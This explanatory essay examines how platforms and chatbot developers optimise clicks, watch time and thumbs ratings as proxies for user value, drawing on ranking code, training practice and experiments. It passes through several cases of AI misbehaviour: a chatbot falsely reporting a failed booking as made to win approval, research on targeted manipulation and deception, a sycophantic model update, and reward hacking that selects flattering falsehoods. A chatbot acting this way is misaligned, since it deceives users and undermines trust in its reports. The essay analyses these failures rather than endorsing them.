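# Optimising clicks and thumbs-up instead of user value

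## What platforms measure and how they optimise it

Video sites, social networks, search engines and chatbots adjust what they show or say according to what their users do. Those actions can be a poor guide to how well the service worked. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to book a restaurant table. The booking fails, but the chatbot replies that the table is reserved. The user, who cannot see the error message, presses thumbs-up, and the company records a satisfied customer who has no reservation. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll describes experiments that put simulated users in this position.

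Platforms want to benefit their users but mostly see what those users click, watch and rate. A system that learns to increase clicks, viewing and ratings can succeed while users get less of what they value.

*User value* is the benefit a person gets from a service, though accounts of that benefit differ. A *behavioural signal* is a recorded user action, such as a click, a minute watched or a thumbs-up. *Engagement* is how much people use or react to a service, as measured by behavioural signals. A company that optimises engagement because it cannot observe user value is using engagement as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity in place of the one that matters. Engagement gives some information about user value, but a user may also reply to a post out of anger or watch a video out of temptation, as Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a study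 on Twitter data.

### Implicit and explicit signals

Implicit signals are by-products of use, such as which result someone clicked, how long a video played or where they stopped scrolling. Explicit signals come from controls for expressing a view, such as a like, thumbs-down or "not interested" button.

The line between explicit and implicit feedback is blurry. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people shape their recommendations, divides implicit feedback into unintentional and intentional kinds. Someone who lets a cooking video run to the end to get more like it is using watch time as a request, but the log records that time the same way it would if they had fallen asleep.

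Explicit signals are usually better evidence of what users value. Milli and colleagues argue that a like gives more reason than a click to believe that a user values an item. But explicit signals are much rarer. According to *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2021), one reader's notes on a paper by YouTube engineers, explicit feedback on the site was so sparse that the engineers had to model satisfaction from noisy implicit signals. An explicit signal can also be wrong, as the thumbs-up for the missing restaurant table was, because it reflects how the user felt when they pressed the button, based on what they knew then.

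### How a recommender system ranks

A *recommender system* is software that predicts users' reactions to items and ranks the items accordingly. Running a large model over every video or post would take too much computation, so the work happens in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system in which one model generates a short list of candidates and a separate model ranks them.

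X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusual amount of its ranking code, first in 2023 and in several versions since. It was the first major social platform to release its scoring formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The basic ranking steps have stayed much the same across versions.

1. The software gathers candidates. In the 2025 code, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, it collects some 1,700 posts each time a user opens the For You feed. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests find the rest.
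2. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that safety checks have flagged. Some filters run before the ranking and some after it.
3. A model predicts how this particular user will react to each remaining post. X (2026), in the documentation for its May release, lists fifteen possible actions. They include liking, replying, reposting, clicking and dwelling on the post, and also blocking or muting its author and reporting the post.
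4. The software multiplies the probability of each action by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. It also lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

The fourth step is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Li and Gao (2026) observe in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the two parts of the score, probabilities and weights, differ in kind. The probabilities predict how users will react, and the platform can check them against what users do. The weights are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth, and no amount of click data can show that this judgement is correct.

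In the 2023 version of X's algorithm, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. X lowered the weight of a reply to 5.0 in the version it published in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports an interpretation of the same release in which following the author counts about 4 and copying the post's link counts about 20, as much as forty likes.

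In an invented example that counts only likes and replies, a pleasant post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. At the August 2026 weights, it scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. An irritating post with a 4% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.32, so it ranks higher even though it would get only a fifth as many likes. At the 2023 weights, its lead would have been larger, 0.83 against about 0.24.

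Negative weights lower a post's score. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each code release with the help of an AI model, puts the August weight for "not interested" at −43.2. At that value, a 1% chance that a viewer presses the button takes 0.43 off a post's score, enough to sink either post in the example. By his reading, X had changed this weight four times by early December, when it stood at −55.72, and the weight for a like had risen to 0.708. Mick is an amateur working from incomplete code, but if he is even roughly right, any published list of weights goes out of date within weeks.

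How much a reply should count is open to dispute. Li and Gao presume that X weights replies heavily because an effortful reaction is better evidence of quality. The model that Milli and colleagues fitted to Twitter data ranked the actions differently. In that model, a retweet was stronger evidence that the user valued a post than a reply was, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. That order depends on the assumption that people do not value posts on which they click "See less often". The large weight on replies may also partly make up for their rarity, since an uncommon action needs a large weight to affect the total.

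Outsiders can see the form of this calculation more clearly than its contents. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the running code depends on a model, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

### How companies train a chatbot

A chatbot writes new answers rather than selecting from existing ones, so its developers train the model in advance to write the kind of answer that scores well. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The pre-trained model can continue almost any document but is not yet a dependable assistant.

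OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two later stages in training the models behind ChatGPT. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Developers repeat this over a great many prompts.

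The rating combines several reward signals. OpenAI's list includes whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. A program can check some of these directly, such as the answer to a sum. For others, developers commonly train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers by predicting how people would judge or react to them, because no staff could read everything the chatbot writes during training. Developers can use past thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train this model.

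Training a chatbot, like ranking a feed, requires someone to decide how much each signal counts. OpenAI states that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's resulting behaviour. A feed operator can change a weight and re-sort the posts, but a chatbot's signal weighting has already shaped the model by the time anyone uses it. Undoing the effect usually takes further training or a return to an earlier version.

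### How a test decides which version users get

Before releasing a new version to everyone, companies commonly run an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives random groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. The team then launches the version that does better on its chosen measures. At OpenAI, as of May 2025, this test followed safety checks, evaluations on prepared questions and hands-on trials by staff. A small number of users received the candidate model, and the company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

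Random assignment gives good evidence about causes, but only for the quantity the test measures. A test that measures clicks can show that the new version caused more clicks, but not whether it also benefited users more.

The same signal can be both the training target and the launch criterion. For YouTube's 2016 system, engineers trained the ranking model to predict expected watch time, which they preferred to clicks. They also used watch time to judge live A/B tests, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), a third-party summary. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in both roles for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

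When a platform uses the same signal for training and evaluation, the evaluation is a weak check on the training. Suppose users tend to reward good news whether or not it is true. Training on their thumbs-up ratings will produce more false good news, and a test that counts those ratings will score the change as an improvement. A measure with different weaknesses might catch the error.

Testing also adds to the *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a system selects or trains for a higher score on its measure. A company that runs hundreds of tests and keeps the winner of each is selecting for its metric, even if it never trains a model on that metric directly. This selection affects the data the company collects afterwards. Milli and colleagues caution that users of an algorithm that has long aimed at clicks may click more for reasons that have nothing to do with value. Their concern is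 an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is made a target.

### Why cheap signals win

Companies train on thumbs ratings and clicks first of all because they already have them. Carroll explains that, for chatbots, feedback data is free, many firms have a store of it, and training on it could improve the user's experience, personalise the product more closely and increase its use.

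Small changes in these signals are also easier to detect than small changes in survey answers. Suppose a change to the platform raises the share of users who take some action from 50% to 50.5%. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 16 × 0.25 / 0.005², or 160,000 users in each group, to detect that difference reliably. A large platform may see that many users in an hour. To detect a difference of the same size in survey answers, when one in a hundred people replies, the company would have to survey 16 million users in each group.

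Low response rates are an obstacle to asking users directly. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes building a news recommender whose developers wanted surveys partly to learn about "passive" readers, whose behaviour reveals little. They cut the weekly questionnaire to one item for each thing they wanted to measure, but very few readers took part, and the team began to consider incentives. Users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, left most requests for a rating unanswered, according to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026).

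The same MovieLens study gives good reason to think that easily collected signals are popular for reasons other than their accuracy. Members guessed how they would rate a particular film, and that one guess predicted their later rating better than all the machine signals combined. Adding it to those signals cut the forecast error by a quarter. The comparison somewhat favours the guess, since the outcome was also a rating by the same person. Still, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), which reviews earlier work on video platforms, similarly concludes that questionnaires measure satisfaction more accurately, while behavioural signals are easier to collect and available at larger scale.

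Some companies use a longer-term measure called *retention*, the share of users who come back after a set period. It takes weeks to measure and is still a record of behaviour. People return to a service out of habit or because their friends are on it, as well as because it does them good. Other outcomes would show more directly whether the service helped, such as whether a student understood the subject by the end of the year, or whether a chatbot's advice about a quarrel left the two people on better terms. These outcomes emerge months later and outside the platform's logs, and by then the company has usually replaced the version that gave the advice.

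## What users do and what they value

A student who understands the subject by the end of the year has clearly gained something from a tutoring chatbot, but most cases are less clear. Someone may enjoy an evening on a video site, regret it the next morning and do the same again that night. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the site served that person well, because they define user value differently. The four main accounts define it as what people choose, what they say they want, what they would endorse on reflection, or how well their lives go.

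### Four accounts of user value

Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a *revealed preference*. If a viewer picks a cooking video when they could have picked another video or gone to bed, then on this account the cooking video was worth most to them. The case for trusting choices is that the viewer knows how tired they are, what makes them laugh and what else they could be doing, while the platform knows very little of this. A choice also takes time or money, so it is harder to fake than an opinion.

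Choices with larger stakes support this view better than clicks do. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked 19,923 US users of four platforms how much money they would want to deactivate an account for a month. The researchers offered to carry out the deal with a few randomly chosen respondents, which gave everyone a reason to answer truthfully. The average ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook, which suggests that users value these platforms.

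A *stated preference* is one that a person reports when asked. People can state things that their behaviour cannot show, such as a reason, an intention or a wish for something that is not on offer. Readers cannot click on local news if their feed has none, but they can ask for it. YouTube's viewer surveys rely on stated preferences, as did a well-known audit of Twitter's feed. The weakness is that people do not have to act on their answers. Someone who asks for uplifting documentaries may then watch a crime show, and it is hard to know whether the answer described their taste or the person they would like to be.

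Reflective endorsement is what a person would want if they had the relevant facts, time to think and no temptation. It allows for mistakes in people's choices and answers but still relies on their own standards. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping to have it moved out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill.

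Nobody observes what users would endorse on reflection, so whoever estimates it can easily substitute their own opinion. Even a person's actual reflections can be one-sided. For example, a viewer who stayed up late watching feels tired at breakfast but no longer feels the enjoyment.

On the remaining account, a service benefits people if it improves their health, friendships, knowledge, mood or other parts of their lives, regardless of what they want. The argument for this account is that a service can shape what people want. A feed might leave someone so used to outrage that they would endorse it even after careful thought, and a defender of this account can still hold that the feed has harmed them. But somebody has to decide which things make a life go well and how much each one counts.

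Any account of user value that lets a platform set aside users' choices is open to the objection of *paternalism*, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. A nurse who comes off a late shift may have good reason to watch comedy until two in the morning. A designer who demotes the comedy to help her sleep knows less about her night than she does, and works for a company with its own interests. The objection is strongest when a platform acts on its own idea of a good life. It is much weaker against a time limit that the nurse sets herself, because both the limit and the temptation to break it are hers.

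Platforms that follow users' choices still have to decide which choices to follow. Ranking by clicks gives great weight to decisions that people make in a second and almost none to slower ones, such as deciding to delete the app.

### Three hard cases

The accounts give different answers in cases like these:

- A viewer means to watch one video at eleven at night, watches until two and regrets it at breakfast.
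- A user asks a chatbot whether he can deduct his family holiday from his taxes because he answered some work emails on the beach. The chatbot correctly tells him that he cannot, and he presses thumbs-down.
- A viewer watches a confident, well-made video whose central claim is false. She enjoys it, believes it and never finds out.

| Account of user value | The late night | The tax answer | The false video |
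|---|---|---|---|
| What people choose | Good, since he kept watching | Bad, if the thumbs-down is the choice that counts | Good |
| What they say they want | Good at midnight, bad at breakfast | Bad | Good |
| What they would endorse on reflection | Usually bad | Good | Bad, once she has the facts |
| How their lives go | Bad if the lost sleep matters | Good, since he avoids a penalty | Bad if the belief harms her, or if knowing the truth is part of a good life |

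Some of these verdicts depend on which choice or statement one counts. If the late-night viewer deletes the app at breakfast, that is also a choice, and a defender of revealed preference needs a rule for deciding which choice reveals what he values. The man with the tax question would probably say in a survey that he wants accurate answers from a chatbot. That general wish conflicts with his thumbs-down, though both are stated preferences.

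The false video is the hardest of these for a platform to detect. A survey the next morning would detect the regretted night, but no survey would detect the false video, because the viewer would click on it again, give it five stars and sincerely recommend it to a friend. To find the problem, someone has to check the claim itself or see what happens when the viewer acts on it. A platform that does either relies on something other than its users' reactions and needs a defensible way to decide what is true.

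### The objection that nobody can measure it

Engineers who build recommender systems can fairly reply that there is no agreed way to measure whether a system is "aligned with users". Nearly everyone would prefer a modern recommender's suggestions to a random selection from the catalogue, so by that standard the software already serves its users. Critics who want a higher standard should propose one that can be measured, because otherwise a team cannot tell whether its changes are helping.

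Even when users say what they want, their answers can be hard to act on. Suppose a film service starts recommending the documentaries that its subscribers say they want, and more subscribers cancel. The new recommendations may have been worse for them, or the old ones may have kept people subscribed who did not much value the service.

An engineer at a subscription business could argue that its income depends on whether people think the service is worth the price, regardless of how many hours they watch. This is partly right, because a monthly payment is better evidence of value than an hour of autoplay, but people also keep paying for subscriptions they have forgotten.

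Beating a random selection is a very low bar, however. Some people try to switch off a site's recommendations because they stay longer than they want to, and they might well agree that the recommendations are better than random ones. A more useful minimum is that the recommender leaves people better off than they would be without it. Testing that requires a comparison with life without the recommender, which an experiment can provide but a platform's logs cannot. Evidence is also possible without one agreed measure of value, just as doctors learn a good deal from blood pressure, pain and survival even though medicine has no single measure of health.

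### How a longer session can be better or worse for the user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan built a model to show how a platform run only to benefit its users can go wrong when its operators judge success by how long users stay. Each user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app.

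The user sees one item after another. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v on average. After each item, the interest continues with probability q. If q is 0.8, the interest has a one-in-five chance of ending each time, so it lasts five items on average. In general, the average is 1/(1−q) items. For every item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

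When the reflective self has had enough, the user can leave only if the impulsive self does not reach for the next item first. It does so with probability p after each item. The unwanted extra items therefore average p/(1−p). They are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost W each. Adding the two stages together gives:

session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net benefit = v/(1−q) − W × session length

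The reflective self foresees all of this and never opens the app if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| q | p | Useful items | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 5 | 5.7 | 10.7 expected, so the user stays away | −0.7 if the user came |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

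Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the session 50% longer but cuts the benefit by three-quarters. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 instead lengthens the session from 6 items to 11 and more than doubles the benefit. A team that measures only session length would count both changes as successes.

Kleinberg and colleagues call content with a high p "moreish", a word for food that is hard to stop eating. If the team in this example kept making its content more moreish, sessions would grow longer until p reached five-sixths, or about 0.83. Sessions at that point are the longest the platform can achieve this way, but they are worth nothing to the user, who quits if p rises any further. This sudden exit resembles the familiar case of a heavy user who one day announces that they are deleting their account.

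Moreish content is not always bad for users. Suppose that more tempting items are also better, so that v rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as p goes from 0 towards 1, with q still at 0.8. The benefit is greatest at a p of about 0.55, where a session lasts about 6 items. Session length is greatest at a p of about 0.9, where the user goes through more than 14 items and gains nothing. Engagement and benefit therefore rise together at first, but benefit then falls while sessions keep getting longer. A team that had seen both rise could not tell from session length that benefit had started to fall.

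Long sessions can also mislead when the impulsive self plays no part. Suppose a rambling series of instructional videos has q = 0.9, v = 1.3 and p = 0. The user watches ten videos for a total benefit of 3. A tighter series with q = 0.8 and v = 2 gives a benefit of 5 in five videos. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the model allows only these two kinds of failure. If the content with the longest sessions is worse for the user than some alternative with shorter ones, then compared with the best available content, it either is more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer but gives less per item.

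Other data could help separate the cases. If people who open the app stay longer but fewer people open it, the content has probably become more moreish. A platform could also ask users how long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they actually stayed.

All of this assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, a perspective that Kleinberg and colleagues openly adopt. A defender of revealed preference could say that the reflective self enjoyed five of the session's nine items and the impulsive self enjoyed the other four, and see no reason to count only the first five. The model also assumes that users can accurately forecast the value of a visit, and it leaves out habits. If people underestimate how long they will stay, they may keep opening an app that leaves them worse off, and the company will not see a fall in visits that could alert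 it to the problem.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Experiments can test some of this by changing how much people use a service and measuring the effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and had less polarised political views.

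Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small change that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Judging Facebook by its effect on people's lives then means weighing this gain against poorer knowledge of the news, and the experiment can't determine how much each should count.

When the four weeks were over, the participants who had left Facebook used it much less than before, and they asked for less money to give it up again. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual measures overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. The price people put on an account seems to depend partly on their recent use of it. If so, the average of $101 a month that Aral and colleagues found partly reflects habit, though nobody knows how much.

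A much larger experiment in 2020 found a smaller improvement in mood. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the presidential election. They offered the others $25 to stay away for the first week only, so that everyone experienced deactivating an account. At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

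On an index of the three answers, the Facebook group did better than its control group by 0.060 standard deviations and the Instagram group by 0.041. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be chance. The Instagram result is weaker because the researchers tested many outcomes, some of which would look significant by luck, and the effect no longer met their threshold once they corrected for this. Reason (2025) criticised a post on X about the study for emphasising both improvements even though the researchers had reported that the Instagram one was not significant after the correction.

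For comparison, psychological interventions improve emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the Facebook effect. But it is hard to draw conclusions about social media as a whole from these small effects, partly because data from participants' phones showed that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other phone use. Participants in the 2018 study reported moving more of their time offline, but that study relied on self-reports.

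The study also missed the people who valued their accounts most, because only those who would deactivate for $25 a week could take part. Each participant left while their friends stayed, which is a different experience from everyone leaving together. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

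### Letting people set their own limits

A deactivation experiment shows how people feel without a service, but not whether they were using it more than they wanted to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested that directly in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded how they used their Android phones. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, a broader group than "social media" suggests.

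The researchers offered one random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. The lasting difference is evidence of habit formation, since using the apps less during the payment period made people use them less afterwards.

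A separate random draw gave some participants a feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override it immediately. The surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their ideal screen time but offered no payment for doing so. 78% set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the feature. People who always kept to their planned use would have little reason to pay for it.

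Someone who sets a limit at noon may be tired and want to be entertained at eleven that night, and it isn't obvious why the earlier preference should count for more. One partial reason is that most participants still kept binding limits in the final weeks of the experiment, after many evenings of living with them, though they could have loosened them for the following day.

The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure comes from a model and is more than twice the 22 minutes that people cut when they could set limits. The model's figure is higher because the apps are habit-forming. Overuse today raises the desire to use them tomorrow, so removing the self-control problem for good should have a larger effect than a 12-week trial can show. This is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on assumptions about how quickly habits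 fade and how demand responds. The participants had also chosen to join a study about phone use at the start of the pandemic. When the researchers reweighted the sample to look more like the US population, the estimated effect grew.

Participants also repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps. The control group underestimated its use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded participants of their recent use. An error of that size is a modest problem for the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which users foresee how they will use an app when they open it.

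The effect averaged 48 minutes a day but varied widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a later account of the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over an hour for 32%. About 42% said they did not want to change how much they used their phones. A platform that cut everyone's use by a third would therefore override many people who were content, which is what critics of paternalism worry about. A limit that people set for themselves mostly affects those who want one.

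People can also benefit from a product they use too much. Under simplifying assumptions, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs the average user $4.62 every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Other estimates put the yearly benefit to US consumers from a single platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. Among people paid to use the apps less, overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Measures of happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression showed no clear change.

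Allcott and colleagues use these results to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones, which helps with the late-night case. They call a feature addictive if people would turn it down when choosing in advance but use it when it is in front of them, and merely engaging if people would also choose more of it in advance. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so the only way to tell them apart is to find out what users want when they are away from the feature.

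### Products that people use and wish did not exist

People can plan perfectly, follow their plans and still be worse off because a product exists. Suppose most students at a college follow campus life on one app. A student who dislikes the app might join anyway, because being the only one who misses the news is worse for her than using it. She would be better off if nobody used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) called this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* and tested for it among more than 1,000 US college students in 2023.

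The students named the smallest payment they would accept to go without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To discourage false answers, the researchers used a procedure in which a random draw sets the offer, and the deal goes ahead only if the offer is at least as high as the student's figure. A student who names too high a figure may miss a payment they would have accepted, and one who names too low a figure may have to give up the app for less than they wanted.

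Current users answered three versions of the question, with these average results:

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, after the other participants have had offers to deactivate too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students at the university, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

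The average student who uses TikTok would want $55 to give it up for four weeks while others kept using it, but would pay $24 for all participants on campus to give it up together. Both figures come from choices with money at stake, so revealed preference supports opposite conclusions about whether TikTok benefits these students. Adding the two amounts implies that being the only student without TikTok for four weeks is about $79 worse than nobody having it. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53.

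These averages combine very different views. About 60% of TikTok users would pay to have everyone leave, but only 46% of Instagram users would, so most Instagram users in the sample were not in the trap. Among users who preferred a world without the platform, the most common reason they gave for still using it was fear of missing out, for both TikTok and Instagram.

The students' answers might only reflect a dislike of technology companies, or enjoyment of the thought of making everyone put their phones down. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation and map apps, which should do little harm to non-users. Students still placed a large positive value on the existence of these apps. A general dislike of technology would have lowered that value too.

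Users' stated preferences differ somewhat from what they are willing to pay for. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 33% of TikTok users said, when asked directly, that they would prefer to live in a world without the app, although 60% would pay for a campus without it for a month. The gap was reversed for Instagram, where 57% said they would prefer a world without the app and 46% would pay. Some of the mismatch may arise because losing an app on one campus for a month differs from living in a world without it. Still, the TikTok figures show that people are not always more negative about social media in what they say than in what they choose.

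Fear of missing out alone doesn't easily explain the middle row of the table either. TikTok users would still want $39 to leave when many others might have left, though they would pay for everyone to leave together. Bursztyn and colleagues point to research suggesting people value having something others lack.

The samples limit how far these results generalise. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey chose to take part in the deactivation study, and women were overrepresented. Students on one campus may also care more about what their peers are doing than older users do. The results are also limited because the campus-wide shutdown would happen only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower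 value on the platform's existence, so doubts about the shutdown probably made the trap look smaller than it is.

Aral and colleagues had a far larger and more representative sample and concluded that social media creates a great deal of value. Their result is compatible with the trap because they asked each person to imagine leaving while everyone else stayed. The $91 a month that Instagram users wanted for leaving could compensate them for losing the pleasure of using it, for being left out, or for both.

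The trap also makes retention harder to interpret. A company can keep more users by improving the product or by making it more unpleasant to be without. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the green bubbles in which iPhones display messages from Android users may make it more unpleasant to be without an iPhone, because they make the person without one stand out. An ordinary A/B test would have trouble telling an improvement from added pressure to stay, because both groups live among the same other users and neither is compared with people for whom the product does not exist.

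## Why a correlated signal can fail once it is optimised

Clicks and user value usually go together, because people click on what interests them, and a video that nobody clicks on usually has little value to them. An imperfect measure that tends to rise and fall with value therefore works well enough for choosing between two ordinary videos, but it can fail badly when a platform searches a large collection for the highest scores.

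### One hundred videos

In an invented collection of 100 videos, 95 are honest. Their click rates are spread evenly from 1% to 10%, and each video's value to a viewer equals its click rate, so a 7% click rate means a value of 7. The other five have misleading titles and a click rate of 12%, but each has a value of −5 because they waste viewers' time and misinform them.

Across the whole collection, clicks and value have a modest positive correlation of about 0.33, so an analyst might well recommend showing only the most-clicked videos. The results depend on how strictly the platform applies this advice.

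| Videos shown | Mean click rate | Mean value |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5.8% | 4.98 |
| 50 most clicked | 8.3% | 6.60 |
| 20 most clicked | 10.0% | 5.75 |
| 10 most clicked | 10.9% | 2.40 |
| 5 most clicked | 12.0% | −5.00 |

Mild selection raises mean value, which peaks at 6.70 when the platform shows the top 40. After that, each cut removes only honest videos, so the five misleading ones grow from an eighth of the top 40 to half of the top 10. The click rate rises at every step, so a team that watched only clicks would see steady improvement.

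Across the whole collection, the correlation between clicks and value is +0.33, but this mostly reflects the ordinary videos. Among the 50 most clicked, the correlation is about −0.49. A platform that shows only the top of its ranking needs to know how clicks and value are related there, which it cannot learn from the overall correlation.

The outcome also depends on where the misleading videos rank. If their click rate were 6%, they would drop out by the time the platform showed only the top 40, and value would keep rising to 9.81 for the top five.

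### The argument in five premises

The example illustrates a general argument:

1. The platform optimises a proxy for user value.
2. The proxy ranks some options above others that are worth more to users.
3. The harder the platform optimises, the more it selects those overrated options.
4. Past some point, raising the proxy further lowers user value.
5. Because the proxy is still rising, the platform does not notice the fall.

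If all five premises hold, a platform will make its service worse for users while its metrics improve. None is true by definition, though premise 2 comes closest. Premises 4 and 5 are the hardest to test because testing them requires a measure of value other than the proxy.

Premise 1 is about company practice, and published code and documents can largely settle it. A weighted sum of proxies is still a proxy, even if bad content is less likely to score well on a good mix, so a company that combines several signals is still optimising a proxy. X, for example, adds up predictions of many reactions, and OpenAI combines thumbs ratings with checks for correctness and safety. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) raises another difficulty, which is that training never fully achieves the objective engineers set, because the model may be too small to represent the best behaviour,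 its data are limited, and training stops short of the optimum. A feed trained to maximise clicks will therefore not quite maximise them. There is no reason to expect these shortfalls to favour users, though, and the paper treats them as a further gap between what developers intend and what they get.

A proxy can be wrong about every option and still be a good target, which is a problem for careless versions of premise 2. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives the example of a score that exceeds the true value by the same amount for every option. It ranks the options correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. The errors that matter are those that change the ranking, and some of these are almost certain with a signal as simple as a click. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that a score compresses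 many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same mark. Likewise, a viewer who enjoyed a true video and one who enjoyed a false video can leave identical records. How common and how serious such errors are is an empirical question.

Premise 3 assumes that the search can reach the overrated options. Suppose a chatbot produces a flattering falsehood once in 1,000 answers, and its reward model gives that answer the top score. If the chatbot writes 10 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it has about a 1% chance of picking the falsehood. With 1,000 answers, the chance is 63%. A weak search may never find a rare error that a stronger one finds regularly. On a video site, overrated options can also become more common, because creators make more of what gets clicks.

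The most doubtful claim is premise 4. In the example, value rose by about a third before it began to fall, so a company that stopped at the top 40 would have helped its users. Value might also level off, or keep rising more slowly than the proxy. Wahi points to earlier work that found four possible patterns as a system selects harder on a reward model's score: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. All four are compatible with an imperfect proxy.

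Companies can reply to premise 5 that they look at more than one number. Users who feel cheated complain, give poor survey answers or leave, and the company may notice in time. The standard technical check helps much less. Engineers usually test a trained model on data they kept out of training, which exposes *overfitting*, where the model has memorised its examples and does worse on new ones. In *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training chatbots, Lambert contrasts this with *over-optimisation*, where the model scores better even on new data, but the score no longer reflects what users want. Similarly, new viewers would click on the five misleading videos just as readily as the original viewers did.

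### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace that wording to Keith Hoskin and credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

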